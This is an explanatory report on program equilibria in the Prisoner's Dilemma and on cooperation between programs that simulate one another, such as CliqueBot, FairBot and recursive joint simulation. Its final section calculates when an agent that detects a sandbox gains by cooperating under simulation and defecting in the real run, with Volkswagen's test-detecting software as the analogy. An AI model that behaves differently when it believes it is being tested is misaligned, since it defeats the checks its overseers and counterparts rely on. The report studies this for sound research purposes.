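# Simulation, proof, commitment and hardware attestation as grounds for cooperation between AI agents that can detect a sandbox

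## Games between programs that can inspect each other

Open-source game theory studies players who can read each other's decision procedures. In ordinary game theory, each player may know the other's options and preferences, but not how the other will reason about them. That assumption is fair for human players but fits computer programs less well, because one party can give another the source code. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) lists AI agents, smart contracts and language models that follow written prompts among the things such games could model. Players with this access can reach cooperation that the ordinary theory rules out. If one of them can tell a trial run from the real game, whether they can still cooperate in this way depends on how they use the access.

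### The standard game

Two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. Cooperating gives the other player 3, and defecting gives the defector 1. Each player cares only about their own total. The table lists player 1's total first.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

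A one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is played only once, so neither player can punish the other in a later round. If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better by 1 in both cases, so it strictly dominates cooperating. Player 2 faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone.

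The dominance argument compares player 1's two options while holding player 2's action fixed. That step fails when player 2's action can depend on how player 1 decides.

### Submitting programs instead of actions

In a program game, each player submits a program that takes the text of the other player's program as input and outputs an action. The notation p₁(p₂) means the action that program p₁ outputs when given the text of p₂. Each player receives the payoff listed in the game's payoff table for the actions p₁(p₂) and p₂(p₁). The pair (p₁, p₂) is a program equilibrium if it is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, meaning that neither player could earn more by submitting a different program while the other player's program stayed the same.

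Some programs never stop, so the definition needs a rule for them. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) allows only programs without loops, and *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Howard, 1988) imposes a time limit. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) mentions a third option, which is to count a program that runs forever as having defected.

Preston McAfee described the idea in an unpublished 1984 paper. Howard arrived at it independently and learned of McAfee's paper just before the 1988 article went to print. Ariel Rubinstein took it up in 1998, and Tennenholtz named the equilibrium in 2004. Howard wanted a clean model of an older argument, that two fully rational players in the same position must reach the same choice by reasoning and should therefore both cooperate. Treating the players as programs let him examine that argument without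 getting into free will. Tennenholtz was thinking of software agents on the internet, and built on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

### CliqueBot

All of these early works contain the same cooperative program, which later authors call CliqueBot. It cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise.

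Writing this program takes a trick because it has to compare its opponent with its own text, and no program can contain a complete copy of itself plus the instructions for comparing. Howard's solution, a 37-line BASIC program, stores a second copy of its instructions as a list of data and goes through the list twice. It first checks that the opponent's instructions match the list, then that the opponent's stored data match it too, so only an exact copy passes both checks. Most later work instead gives every program access to its own source, which leaves the results unchanged, according to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*.

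The next table compares CliqueBot with two programs that ignore their input, CooperateBot and DefectBot. Each entry is the payoff to the program in the row.

| | against CooperateBot | against DefectBot | against CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Two CliqueBots are in equilibrium because neither player can gain by switching programs alone. If player 2 submits CliqueBot, player 1 gets 3 by submitting an exact copy. Any other program differs somewhere in its text, so player 2's CliqueBot defects and player 1 gets at most 1. Defecting would still gain player 1 an extra 1 if player 2's action stayed fixed, but player 1 cannot switch to a defecting program without changing the text that player 2's program reads.

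Howard imagined a tournament with five copies of CliqueBot and five of DefectBot, in which each program plays every other once. With the payoffs of the standard game, each DefectBot scores 9 points, 1 from each of its nine opponents. Each CliqueBot scores 17, with 3 from each of the other four CliqueBots and 1 from each of the five DefectBots.

Access to code makes mutual cooperation possible in equilibrium, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium too. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that every pure equilibrium of the underlying game is also a program equilibrium. Two DefectBots playing each other are an example.

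### One extra space

If player 2 submits CliqueBot with one extra space in it, the program works exactly as before. But each program compares the two texts, finds a difference and defects, so both players get 1. Either player would gain by switching to the other's version, but if both switch at once, the texts still differ.

Harmless differences of this kind are hard to avoid. "If the programs differ, defect, else cooperate" is the same rule in another order, but it also fails the comparison. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that an equality-checking agent in C++ and one in Python will defect against each other. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, calls CliqueBot "a poor citizen" for this reason. Two players who can talk beforehand may agree on a text, but players who write their programs independently, perhaps years apart and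 mainly for other purposes, are unlikely to write the same one by chance.

Memory makes it even harder for programs to recognise each other. Howard counts any stored data that a program uses as part of the program, so two copies with different records of past games are no longer the same type. By that standard, two instances of one AI model with different notes from earlier work would fail to recognise each other.

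Howard suggested comparing only the subroutine that plays this particular game and letting the rest of the program vary. This helps if the subroutine really controls the program's action. Otherwise, a program could include the subroutine to pass the check and then act differently. In the podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld told Daniel Filan about an early tournament in which many entries searched their opponent's code for particular words. As he remembered it, the winner contained the words and defected anyway. Howard had already noted a biological version of this problem, the "green-beard effect", in which a gene produces both a visible label and kindness towards others with the label. Mutants that have the beard without the kindness can exploit it. Comparing the whole text avoids the problem because the text being checked determines the behaviour, but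 almost no two programs would match.

### Which outcomes programs can sustain

Programs that compare each other's text can sustain many outcomes in equilibrium, including mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz's folk theorem shows that the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly those that are feasible and individually rational.

Let player 1 cooperate with probability p and player 2, independently, with probability q. Their expected payoffs are

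u₁ = 3q + (1 − p) and u₂ = 3p + (1 − q).

A pair of payoffs is feasible if some p and q produce it. For example, p = q = 1 produces (3, 3). No p and q produce (4, 4), because the two payoffs add up to 2 + 2p + 2q, which is at most 6.

A pair is individually rational if each player gets at least their threat point, which is the highest payoff they can guarantee when the other player tries to minimize it. Here, player 2 minimizes player 1's payoff by defecting. Player 1's best reply is also to defect, for a payoff of 1, so the threat point is 1 for both players. In terms of the probabilities, a pair is individually rational if 3q ≥ p and 3p ≥ q.

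Some unequal outcomes meet these conditions. If player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates a third of the time, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets about 3.67, and a suitable pair of programs makes this an equilibrium. Payoffs of (0, 4) can't be an equilibrium, because player 1 could guarantee itself at least 1 by submitting DefectBot.

The program behind the theorem extends CliqueBot by including the agreed probabilities for both players and a punishment for each. If the other program's text matches its own, it uses its player number to find its side of the bargain and plays it. If the text differs, it plays the strategy that holds the deviator down to the threat point, which in the standard game means defecting. The theorem takes its name from older "folk theorems" about repeated games, in which players sustain similar bargains by threatening to retaliate in later rounds. Here the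 submitted program already contains the retaliation, so the threat works in a single round.

The theorem does not predict which bargain the players will reach. Two players with different bargains in mind will submit different texts, and each program will then punish the other.

### Other ways to rely on a counterpart

CliqueBot checks only whether its counterpart's text matches its own. The ε-grounded FairBot instead cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs its counterpart and copies the result, so differences in spacing or programming language don't matter. The Löbian FairBot cooperates if it finds a formal proof that its counterpart cooperates with it. Cooper and colleagues favour running the counterpart over looking for a proof, partly because it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network, whereas anyone who has the network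 can run it.

Duclaux and colleagues describe simulation and proof as "two sides of the same coin", because a completed run proves what the program outputs. This holds for the programs they define, which take an opponent's text and return an action, but not for an agent whose output also depends on where it is running.

Two other methods rely less on prediction. A player can make a binding commitment, for instance by handing its program to a machine that both sides trust to carry out whatever the program outputs. An agent can also use remote attestation, in which a processor signs a statement about which code it has loaded. Attestation addresses the risk that a player publishes one program and runs another. The formal program game excludes this risk because the text that the other player reads is by definition the text that runs.

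In practice, agents often have less access to each other than this. Duclaux and colleagues mention agents that can only query a deployed model, or that know only that they come from the same model family. They represent such access as a probability distribution over the programs the counterpart might be. The distribution can range from identifying the true program to giving no information, in which case the players play the ordinary game. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more transparency made more cooperation sustainable.

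### What it means to detect a sandbox

A simulated run is an execution of an agent meant to predict its behavior. The real run is the execution whose output counts. A sandbox is the isolated environment where a simulated run takes place.

The programs in the formal theory are pure functions, so their output depends only on their inputs. If p₁(p₂) is "cooperate" in a simulation, it is also "cooperate" in the real game. Some versions of the theory add random numbers as an input, in which case the probability of each output stays the same. Whoever runs the simulation supplies all the inputs, so the program cannot tell that it is being simulated and could not act on a line of code such as "if this is a simulation, cooperate".

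A deployed agent receives much more than the other player's text. It can read a clock, call servers over a network, consult its memory of earlier dealings and exchange messages with live counterparts. Its action depends on this environment as well as on the text, and the environment in a simulated run may differ from the real one. An agent detects a sandbox when some part of its computation registers such a difference and classifies it as a sign of simulation.

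Suppose an agent asks a public server for the time, then defects if it gets an answer and cooperates if it doesn't. Its counterpart runs it in a sandbox with no network connection, sees it cooperate, and cooperates in return. In the real run the server answers, so the agent defects and gets 4, while the counterpart gets 0. Anybody could spot the offending branch by reading a ten-line program, but a neural network may have no such line, only an equivalent tendency spread across billions of weights.

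The counterpart could try to imitate the missing environment with a fake clock, a fake network and invented correspondents, but these must be consistent with each other and with what the agent remembers. Connecting the sandbox to the real network would avoid this problem, but the agent could then act on the world during the simulation. A simulation can also give a wrong prediction when the agent has no intent to deceive. For example, an agent that falls back on a cautious default whenever a price lookup fails will act differently in isolation.

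Diesel cars are a familiar example. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised official emissions tests. In these tests, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a fixed speed schedule. According to the agency, the software used the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect a test, then switched the emission controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

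The laboratory corresponds to the sandbox, the test to the simulated run, and driving on the road to the real run. The car carried the same software throughout, so confirming which software it was would not have exposed the trick unless someone had also read and understood the code. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed it by fitting the cars with portable equipment and measuring their emissions on the road. Regulators could use that evidence against the manufacturer because it would still be selling cars the following year, but a player in the standard game would get the evidence only after the payoffs had been distributed, too late to act on it.

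## How agents cooperate by running each other

A player who has a counterpart's program can run it as well as read it. A simple program for the standard game could therefore run the counterpart with its own source code as input and copy the result. This program cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot.

The program works if one player submits it openly before the other chooses. If player 1 does so, player 2 gets 3 by submitting a program that cooperates and 1 by submitting a program that defects, so player 2 prefers to cooperate. But if both players submit it, player 1's program runs player 2's program, which runs player 1's program, and so on without end. Neither program ever returns an action.

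### The ε-grounded FairBot

Oesterheld removed the endless loop in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) by adding a biased coin flip, which turns the naive program into the ε-grounded FairBot. In pseudocode:

```
FairBot(counterpart):
    with probability ε:
        return Cooperate
    otherwise:
        return counterpart(FairBot)
```

Suppose two copies play each other with ε = 0.05. In the real run, player 1's copy has a 5% chance of cooperating at once. Otherwise it starts a simulated run of player 2's copy, which also has a 5% chance of cooperating at once and otherwise simulates player 1's copy, and so on. Eventually one of these runs cooperates without starting another. Each run above it copies that action, so player 1's copy cooperates in the real run. Player 2's copy builds its own chain of simulations, usually of a different length, and also cooperates. Both players therefore cooperate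 with certainty, however small ε is.

A chain contains exactly k simulated runs with probability (1 − ε)ᵏε, so the expected number is (1 − ε)/ε, or 19 when ε = 0.05. A larger ε shortens the chains but also makes FairBot easier to exploit, because FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε.

| ε | Expected simulated runs per player, FairBot against FairBot | FairBot's payoff against DefectBot | DefectBot's payoff against FairBot |
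|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 0.95 | 1.15 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

In the interview with Oesterheld, Filan objected that the long chains are wasteful because the repeated runs add no information. Oesterheld agreed, but suggested that a program could check whether its counterpart is another FairBot before running it. If so, every run in the chain would only copy the one below it, and the program could cooperate straight away.

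To see when two FairBots are in equilibrium, suppose player 2 submits FairBot and player 1 submits some other program, which cooperates with probability c when it plays against FairBot. Player 2's FairBot cooperates outright with probability ε. Otherwise it copies a run of player 1's program, which cooperates with probability c. Its total probability of cooperating is ε + (1 − ε)c. Player 1 gets 3 if player 2 cooperates, plus 1 for defecting, so player 1's expected payoff is

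u₁ = 3(ε + (1 − ε)c) + (1 − c) = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)c.

If ε is below 2/3, this payoff rises with c, so player 1 does best by cooperating with certainty. Submitting another FairBot achieves this and gives a payoff of 3. At ε = 2/3, player 1 gets 3 whatever c is. Above 2/3, player 1 would do better to defect, because player 2's program cooperates unconditionally too often for its copying to deter defection. Two FairBots are therefore in equilibrium whenever ε is greater than 0 and at most 2/3.

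The players don't have to choose the same ε. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, any two values up to 2/3 lead to cooperation, as long as at least one is above zero. The naive copying program, which is FairBot with ε = 0, cooperates with a FairBot with a positive ε because the second program's coin flips end the chain of simulations.

### A repeated game in a single move

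Oesterheld compares FairBot to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. In FairBot's chain, the innermost run corresponds to the first round and the real run to the last. Unlike in the repeated game, only the real run affects the payoffs.

Other strategies for repeated games can become programs in the same way. The general version of FairBot, called the ε-grounded πBot, has an opening move and a rule π for responding to a move. With probability ε it plays the opening move. Otherwise it runs its counterpart and applies π to the result. For example, in a game where players choose how much to contribute to a shared project, π might be to contribute slightly more than the counterpart did, which might lead step by step to a better outcome.

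The program shares properties of the strategy it is based on, including how far an opponent can exploit it. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round, so it loses a little to a constant defector. FairBot's small loss to DefectBot comes from the same opening move.

The rule π can respond only to the counterpart's last move, because a simulated run returns a single action without a record of the runs nested inside it. This rules out grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects once and then defects forever, because that strategy depends on the whole history. It also rules out win-stay, lose-switch, which repeats its own last move if the other player cooperated and changes it if the other player defected. A program playing win-stay, lose-switch would need its own last move as an input, so it would have to run itself as well as its counterpart.

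### Why two simulations per call may never halt

Starting two simulated runs each time can make the number of runs grow exponentially. This can also happen with three players, if each program checks both of the others. With ε = 0.05, each run starts 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 further runs on average, so the expected number of runs ten levels down is about 613.

Let h be the probability that a run finishes, along with everything it starts. Either the run stops at once, with probability ε, or it starts two runs that must both finish. This gives

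h = ε + (1 − ε)h²,

which has the solutions h = 1 and h = ε/(1 − ε). For ε below 1/2, the second solution is smaller, and it is the correct one. Cooper and colleagues show that the probability of finishing within any given number of levels never exceeds it. For ε = 0.05 it is about 0.053, and nearly all of that comes from the 5% chance that the original program stops before running anything. Raising ε above 1/2 would make the programs halt, but they would then ignore each other more than half the time.

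In some three-player games, each program needs to simulate only one other. In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player who cooperates gives 1 to every player, including themselves, and each player who defects keeps 2. Each program can pick one of the other two at random, run it and copy its action. Cooper and colleagues show that this sustains cooperation if ε is at most 1/3. A program that observes a defection doesn't need to know who started it, because it can punish only by defecting, which hurts both of the others.

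In other games, a player has to punish the right opponent. Cooper and colleagues describe one where players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which adds 3 to everyone's payoff, or defect, which adds 8 to their own. Player 1 can only punish, by transferring 3 from one of them to the other. Suppose player 1 runs player 2's program and observes a defection. Player 2 may have defected first, or may be punishing player 3 for a defection one level further down in the simulations. If player 2 is punishing player 3, then punishing player 2 would reward player 3, who defected first.

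### Shared random numbers

Cooper and colleagues solve this problem by making all the simulated runs stop together. Every program receives the same endless sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Its time step is the number of values that come before the first one below ε. If ε is 0.05 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.02, the program is on time step 3.

A program on time step 0 plays its opening move. On any later time step, it runs every player's program, including its own, once for each earlier time step. To put a simulated program on an earlier time step, it deletes numbers from the front of the sequence before passing it on. In the example, the real programs pass on these sequences:

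| Sequence that the simulated programs receive | Their time step |
|---|---|
| 0.31, 0.88, 0.02, … | 2 |
| 0.88, 0.02, … | 1 |
| 0.02, … | 0 |

The simulated programs do the same with even shorter sequences, so no chain can go more than three levels deep. Each real program then has a record of what every player did on time steps 0, 1 and 2, and chooses its action based on that record. This lets it play grim trigger or win-stay, lose-switch. In the game where player 1 has to punish the right player, player 1's program can look up who defected first.

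Each program also has its own private random numbers, which could help a player hide a deviation. Oesterheld gave Filan the example of a thief who picks one of 20 resources at random and can be stopped only at that resource. A simulation that uses different random numbers would usually predict the wrong target. Cooper and colleagues therefore let programs punish any simulated program that reads its private numbers. The programs can't limit the punishment to those whose action depends on the numbers, because no algorithm can decide this for every program.

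With shared random numbers, these programs can sustain almost everything that Tennenholtz's can. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem that if a set of payoffs is feasible and gives every player strictly more than their threat point, some equilibrium of these programs achieves it. The players must use the same, sufficiently small ε, but their programs no longer have to be identical. For instance, in the game where player 1 punishes, all three players can cooperate and get 6 each, which exceeds player 1's threat point of 0 and the other two players' threat point of 5.

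"Feasible" has a broader meaning here than in Tennenholtz's theorem, because the players can use the shared numbers to coordinate their actions. For example, two drivers at a crossroads could use them to decide who goes first. In the standard game, coordinating this way adds no feasible payoffs, because each player's payoff is the sum of a part that depends only on their own action and a part that depends only on the other player's.

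The method would be impractically slow if programs repeated every run. With three players, a program on time step 19 would set off 4¹⁹ − 1 runs, or about 275 billion. Only 57 of these are different, because there are three programs and 19 earlier time steps. A program can therefore store the result of each run and reuse it, a technique called memoization. Cooper and colleagues show that, for small ε, memoization reduces the expected running time from infinite to polynomial in 1/ε, provided that the rules for choosing an action are quick to compute.

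The original FairBot needs much less coordination than programs that share random numbers. Filan pointed out that there are many public sources of random numbers, and independent programmers have no way to know which one to use or how to turn it into time steps. Oesterheld accepted this as a drawback of the method. If the players choose slightly different values of ε, their programs still halt but no longer correspond neatly to players in a repeated game. Without any shared random numbers, the programs can sustain fewer outcomes.

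### Recursive joint simulation

In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), a device rather than the players simulates the whole interaction, and it shows the result to all the players before they act.

A device that runs the simulation only once does not produce cooperation in the standard game. Two simulated agents choose first, without having seen a simulation. The real agents watch them and then choose. Because they have seen a simulation, the real agents know that they are real and that nobody will react to what they do. Each gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the simulated agents did, so both defect. Kovarik and colleagues compare this to playing the Prisoner's Dilemma twice when only the second round counts.

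The recursive device gives the simulated agents access to the same device. Each time it tries to run a simulation, it succeeds with probability p and refuses with probability 1 − p. The interaction then goes as follows:

1. The real agents turn to the device. If it refuses, they must act immediately.
2. If it succeeds, it creates a simulated copy of their situation, and the agents in that copy turn to the device as well.
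3. This continues until the device refuses. The innermost pair of agents then acts without having seen a simulation.
4. The pair one level up sees those actions and acts. The next pair up sees the actions of both pairs below it, and so on.
5. The real agents see the complete record and act last. Only their actions determine the payoffs.

If the device refuses 1% of the time, there are 99 levels of simulation on average.

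An agent in this game knows how many simulations are below it, but not whether it is inside one. Each attempt to simulate succeeds or fails independently, so an agent can't infer the number of levels above it from the number below. An agent is real with probability 1 − p and n levels deep with probability pⁿ(1 − p), whatever record it has seen. Kovarik and colleagues assume that the agents care only about real-world payoffs. A simulated agent still has a reason to choose carefully, because its action may influence what the real agents do.

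This game is equivalent to a repeated game that continues after each round with probability p. In the repeated game, the players reach round k with probability pᵏ⁻¹. If we multiply all payoffs by 1 − p to put them on the scale of a single round, round k has weight pᵏ⁻¹(1 − p). In the game with the device, this is the probability that the kth pair of agents to act is the real one. Any pair of strategies therefore earns the same expected payoffs in both games, so the two games have the same equilibria.

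The folk theorem for repeated games also applies when agents simulate each other, so bad outcomes can be equilibria as well as good ones. Two agents who always defect are still in equilibrium, and one agent can extort another, for instance by demanding that it accept exploitation whenever the number of simulations below them is divisible by 10. Kovarik and colleagues expect such outcomes to be rare in practice, because players would probably agree to use the device only if they expected to gain from it.

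How high must p be for cooperation in the standard game? Suppose both agents play grim trigger, so that they cooperate unless the record shows a defection. An agent that has seen no defection considers defecting. With probability 1 − p it is real, and it gets 4 instead of 3, a gain of 1. With probability p it is simulated. The pair above then sees the defection and defects, and so does every pair above that, including the real one. The real agent gets 1 instead of 3, a loss of 2. Defecting doesn't pay if

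(1 − p) × 1 ≤ p × 2,

which means that p must be at least 1/3. The threat is credible, because once the record shows a defection, each agent expects the other to defect and does best by defecting too.

FairBot has the same threshold. It runs its counterpart with probability 1 − ε, which is at least 1/3 when ε is at most 2/3.

A hard limit on the number of simulations would prevent cooperation in the standard game. Suppose the device never goes more than three levels deep. An agent that has seen three simulations knows that it is real, so it defects. An agent that has seen two knows that any pair above it will defect, so it has no reason to cooperate. The same reasoning then applies to an agent that has seen one simulation, and then to an agent that has seen none. The device that simulates only once is the case with a limit of one. Any real device can run only a limited number of simulations,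 so the agents can cooperate this way only if they are uncertain where the limit is.

Cooper and colleagues regard their programs with shared random numbers as roughly a decentralised version of this device, since each program computes the record itself. The device needs an operator whom all the players trust, unless the players can use cryptographic tools to run the simulation jointly. Kovarik and colleagues leave that possibility to future work.

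### When only one side can simulate

Endless loops are not a concern if only one player can simulate the other. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer study this case in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) and assume that each simulation lowers the simulating player's payoff.

In the main example, Alice has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest. A company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. If the AI cooperates, it makes a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble split equally. But Bobble may have instructed the AI to fake a malfunction and take all $150,000. Alice expects this and turns the offer down, so neither gains anything.

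Bobble then shares part of the AI's source code, which allows Alice to pay $7,000 to run it in a sandbox before she decides. If she always did so, Bobble would always cooperate, but then she could save the fee by trusting Bobble blindly. If she always trusted blindly, Bobble would defect. The cooperative equilibrium lies in between, with both sides acting at random:

- Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and trusts blindly with probability 1/6. Bobble can get $25,000 for certain by cooperating, or a one in six chance of $150,000 by defecting, and these are worth the same on average.
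- Bobble defects with probability 7%. Blind trust then exposes Alice to an expected loss of 7% of $100,000, which equals the fee for simulating.

Compared with no deal, Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000. There is still an equilibrium in which Bobble usually defects and Alice walks away without simulating.

A lower fee wouldn't make Alice simulate more often, because her probability of simulating, 5/6, depends only on Bobble's payoffs. If the fee fell to $1,000, Bobble would defect 1% of the time instead of 7%.

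The ability to simulate helps both players in a broad class of trust games like this one, but in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, only the simulator can benefit. Kovařík and colleagues also construct a game in which simulation leaves both players worse off, because they can cooperate only if the simulated player can keep something private.

### Opaque models and unconditional cooperators

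Simulation works even on a large neural network that nobody can interpret, and it treats programs the same if they behave the same. FairBot cooperates even with the Löbian FairBot, which relies on formal proof. But simulation takes computing time. At ε = 0.05, the expected number of simulated runs is 19, and if the programs are AI agents, each one is a full run of an agent.

FairBot's main weakness is that it cooperates with programs that would cooperate even if it defected. Against CooperateBot it gets 3, when it could get 4 by defecting. Filan thought this was a real loss, because some people submit badly written programs and a good program should take advantage of them. Oesterheld guessed that perhaps 30% of the entries in a typical tournament don't do anything useful.

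He was less sure that defecting against CooperateBot is wise when the other player understands the game. Suppose player 2 flips a fair coin to choose between CooperateBot and a program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot. If player 1's program defects against CooperateBot, player 1 gains 1 when player 2 chooses CooperateBot. When player 2 chooses the other program, it defects, and player 1 gets at most 1 instead of 3, a loss of at least 2. On average, player 1 would do better with a program that cooperates with CooperateBot.

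Even a program written to exploit unconditional cooperators would have trouble identifying them. It would need to know whether its counterpart would still cooperate with it if it defected. In a repeated game, a player can find out by defecting once and seeing how the other player responds, but in a program game each program acts only once. The program could run its counterpart against DefectBot, but that would only show how the counterpart treats DefectBot, a different program. A programmer can add a special check, such as defecting against any program that never reads its counterpart's text. Oesterheld said such checks might help to win a tournament but feel like tricks.

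### Where the simulated agent must not be able to tell

All of these methods use a simulated run as evidence about the real run, so each has to assume something about what the simulated agent can know or do. For FairBot, the formula for u₁ assumes that player 1's program cooperates with the same probability, c, when player 2's program simulates it and in the real run. This holds in the formal theory because the program receives the same input both times, but the two probabilities may differ for an agent that can detect a sandbox.

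The programs with shared random numbers give a simulated program the same sequence with some numbers removed from the front. Because the sequence is endless, the simulated program can't tell from what is left that any are missing. Cooper and colleagues can therefore say that it doesn't know it is in a simulation. Their argument covers programs that receive only texts and random numbers, not an agent that can also check a clock.

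Alice needs a weaker assumption in the trust game. Kovařík and colleagues require that the AI either doesn't learn that it is in a simulation or can't act on that knowledge. If the AI will take the same action regardless, recognising the sandbox does Alice no harm.

Kovarik and colleagues define the recursive joint simulation game so that agents can't tell a simulation from reality. The calculation that led to p ≥ 1/3 relies on this assumption, because it uses the same probability p of being in a simulation for every agent. Kovarik and colleagues argue that the assumption is achievable in principle, because an AI agent receives its whole environment as a stream of bits, and whoever controls the stream can make it look the same in both cases.

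Kovarik and colleagues expect that the more an agent has to interact with the outside world, the harder it will be to build a simulation the agent can't tell from reality. In one example, Alice and Bob each want to give money to a charity, but only if the other does too. They authorise a third person, Cecile, to donate up to $100,000 for each of them. Each submits a program that reads a list of earlier donations and outputs an amount, and Cecile runs the recursive simulation on her computer. Kovarik and colleagues are confident that neither program could tell which run was real, as long as Cecile's computer is secure. If the agents instead had to send the money from Alice's and Bob's own online bank accounts, Cecile would have to build copies of the banks' systems that the agents couldn't tell from the originals.

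## What happens when the simulated agent can tell

An agent that can detect a sandbox can cooperate in FairBot's simulated run and defect in the real one. Whether it benefits depends on how reliably it can tell the two runs apart.

### The detection threshold

Suppose player 2 submits an ε-grounded FairBot for the standard game, and player 1 submits an agent that cooperates when it judges that it is being simulated and defects otherwise. The agent makes this judgement with probability d in a simulated run (the hit rate) and probability f in the real run (the false alarm rate).

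The calculation that follows is this report's own. It repeats the earlier one for FairBot, except that player 1's agent now cooperates with probability d in the simulated run and f in the real run. Player 1's expected payoff is therefore

u₁ = 3(ε + (1 − ε)d) + (1 − f).

An agent that always cooperates gets 3. The detecting agent does better exactly when

(1 − f) > 3(1 − ε)(1 − d).

The left side is what player 1 expects to gain by defecting in the real run. The right side is what it expects to lose because it sometimes mistakes the simulated run for the real one and defects, and FairBot copies that defection. The table shows some cases for ε = 0.05.

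| Player 1's agent | d | f | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Detects perfectly | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Detects well | 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.615 | 0.395 |
| Detects poorly | 0.6 | 0 | 2.86 | 0.38 |
| Guesses | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.075 | 1.975 |

With perfect detection, player 1 gets 4 instead of 3 for any ε. If it can only guess, d equals f, and the condition reduces to 1 > 3(1 − ε), or ε > 2/3. FairBot already fails against ordinary programs above that limit, so an agent that can only guess gains nothing new.

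At d = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, the right side is 0.285, so player 1 gains as long as f is below 0.715. The agent can mistake the real run for a simulation seven times in ten and still gain. Adjusting ε barely helps player 2, because lowering it from 0.05 to almost zero raises the right side only from 0.285 to 0.3.

If the agent has no false alarms and ε is close to zero, player 1 gains by trying to cheat FairBot only if the agent's hit rate is above 2/3. This threshold protects player 2 only if player 1 knows the hit rate and cares about the payoff. In the "detects poorly" row, player 1 loses 0.14 compared with cooperating, but player 2 loses 2.62.

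The condition is equivalent to (1 − f)/(1 − d) > 3(1 − ε), which means the verdict "this is real" must be more than about three times as likely in the real run as in a simulated run. An agent can choose how much evidence to demand before it reaches that verdict, so its overall accuracy matters less than one might expect. An extremely cautious agent with d = 0.999 and f = 0.99 recognises only one real run in a hundred, but it almost never defects in a simulation, and its payoff is about 3.007.

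Player 2 would stop submitting FairBot against such an agent, because DefectBot would earn player 2 at least as much in every case, and 1 instead of 0 against perfect detection. Both players would then defect and earn 1 each. Player 1 would therefore be better off with an agent that demonstrably can't detect a sandbox. Kovarik and colleagues identify designing such agents as a problem for future work.

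### Running the agent more than once

Player 2 could run the agent k times and cooperate only if it cooperates every time. If the agent's errors are independent, it passes with probability dᵏ, and the condition becomes

(1 − f) > 3(1 − ε)(1 − dᵏ).

With f = 0 and ε near 0, player 1 gains only if dᵏ is above 2/3. At d = 0.9, the agent passes three runs with probability 0.729, which gives player 1 about 3.19, and four runs with probability 0.656, which gives about 2.97. So player 1 gains with three runs but not with four. At d = 0.99, player 1 gains with up to 40 runs, and at d = 0.999, with up to 405.

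Extra runs take computing time and also make an agent that means to cooperate more likely to fail. If it slips up in 1% of runs, it would pass all 41 only 66% of the time. Two programs that each start several runs may also never halt when they play each other, so player 2 would need shared random numbers or a counterpart that doesn't simulate in return.

Errors may not be independent, which is the bigger problem. Suppose there is a 90% chance that player 2's sandbox has a flaw that the agent recognises. If player 2 uses the same sandbox every time, the agent will recognise the flaw in every run or in none. Its chance of passing is therefore 90% however many runs there are. Using several sandboxes helps only if they have different flaws.

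### Clues inside nested simulations

Recall that in recursive joint simulation an agent is real with probability 1 − p, and that against grim trigger, defecting after a clean record gains 1 in reality and loses 2 in a simulation. Now suppose the agent also notices a clue that is L times as likely in reality as in a simulation. The odds that it is real change from (1 − p) : p to L(1 − p) : p, and defecting pays if L(1 − p) × 1 > p × 2. So the agent needs a clue with a likelihood ratio of

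L > 2p/(1 − p).

The bound is 1 at p = 1/3, which matches the earlier result that cooperation requires p to be at least 1/3. It rises to 18 at p = 0.9 and 198 at p = 0.99.

Nesting requires a more reliable clue because it adds simulated agents. At p = 0.99 there are on average 99 simulations for each real interaction, so before considering the clue, the agent is 99 times as likely to be simulated as real. The clue has to outweigh those odds by a factor of 2, because a mistaken defection loses twice as much as a correct one gains. FairBot runs the detecting agent at most once, so the corresponding bound is only about 3. An agent with no false alarms would need a hit rate above 99.5% to gain in the nested game, compared with 67% against FairBot.

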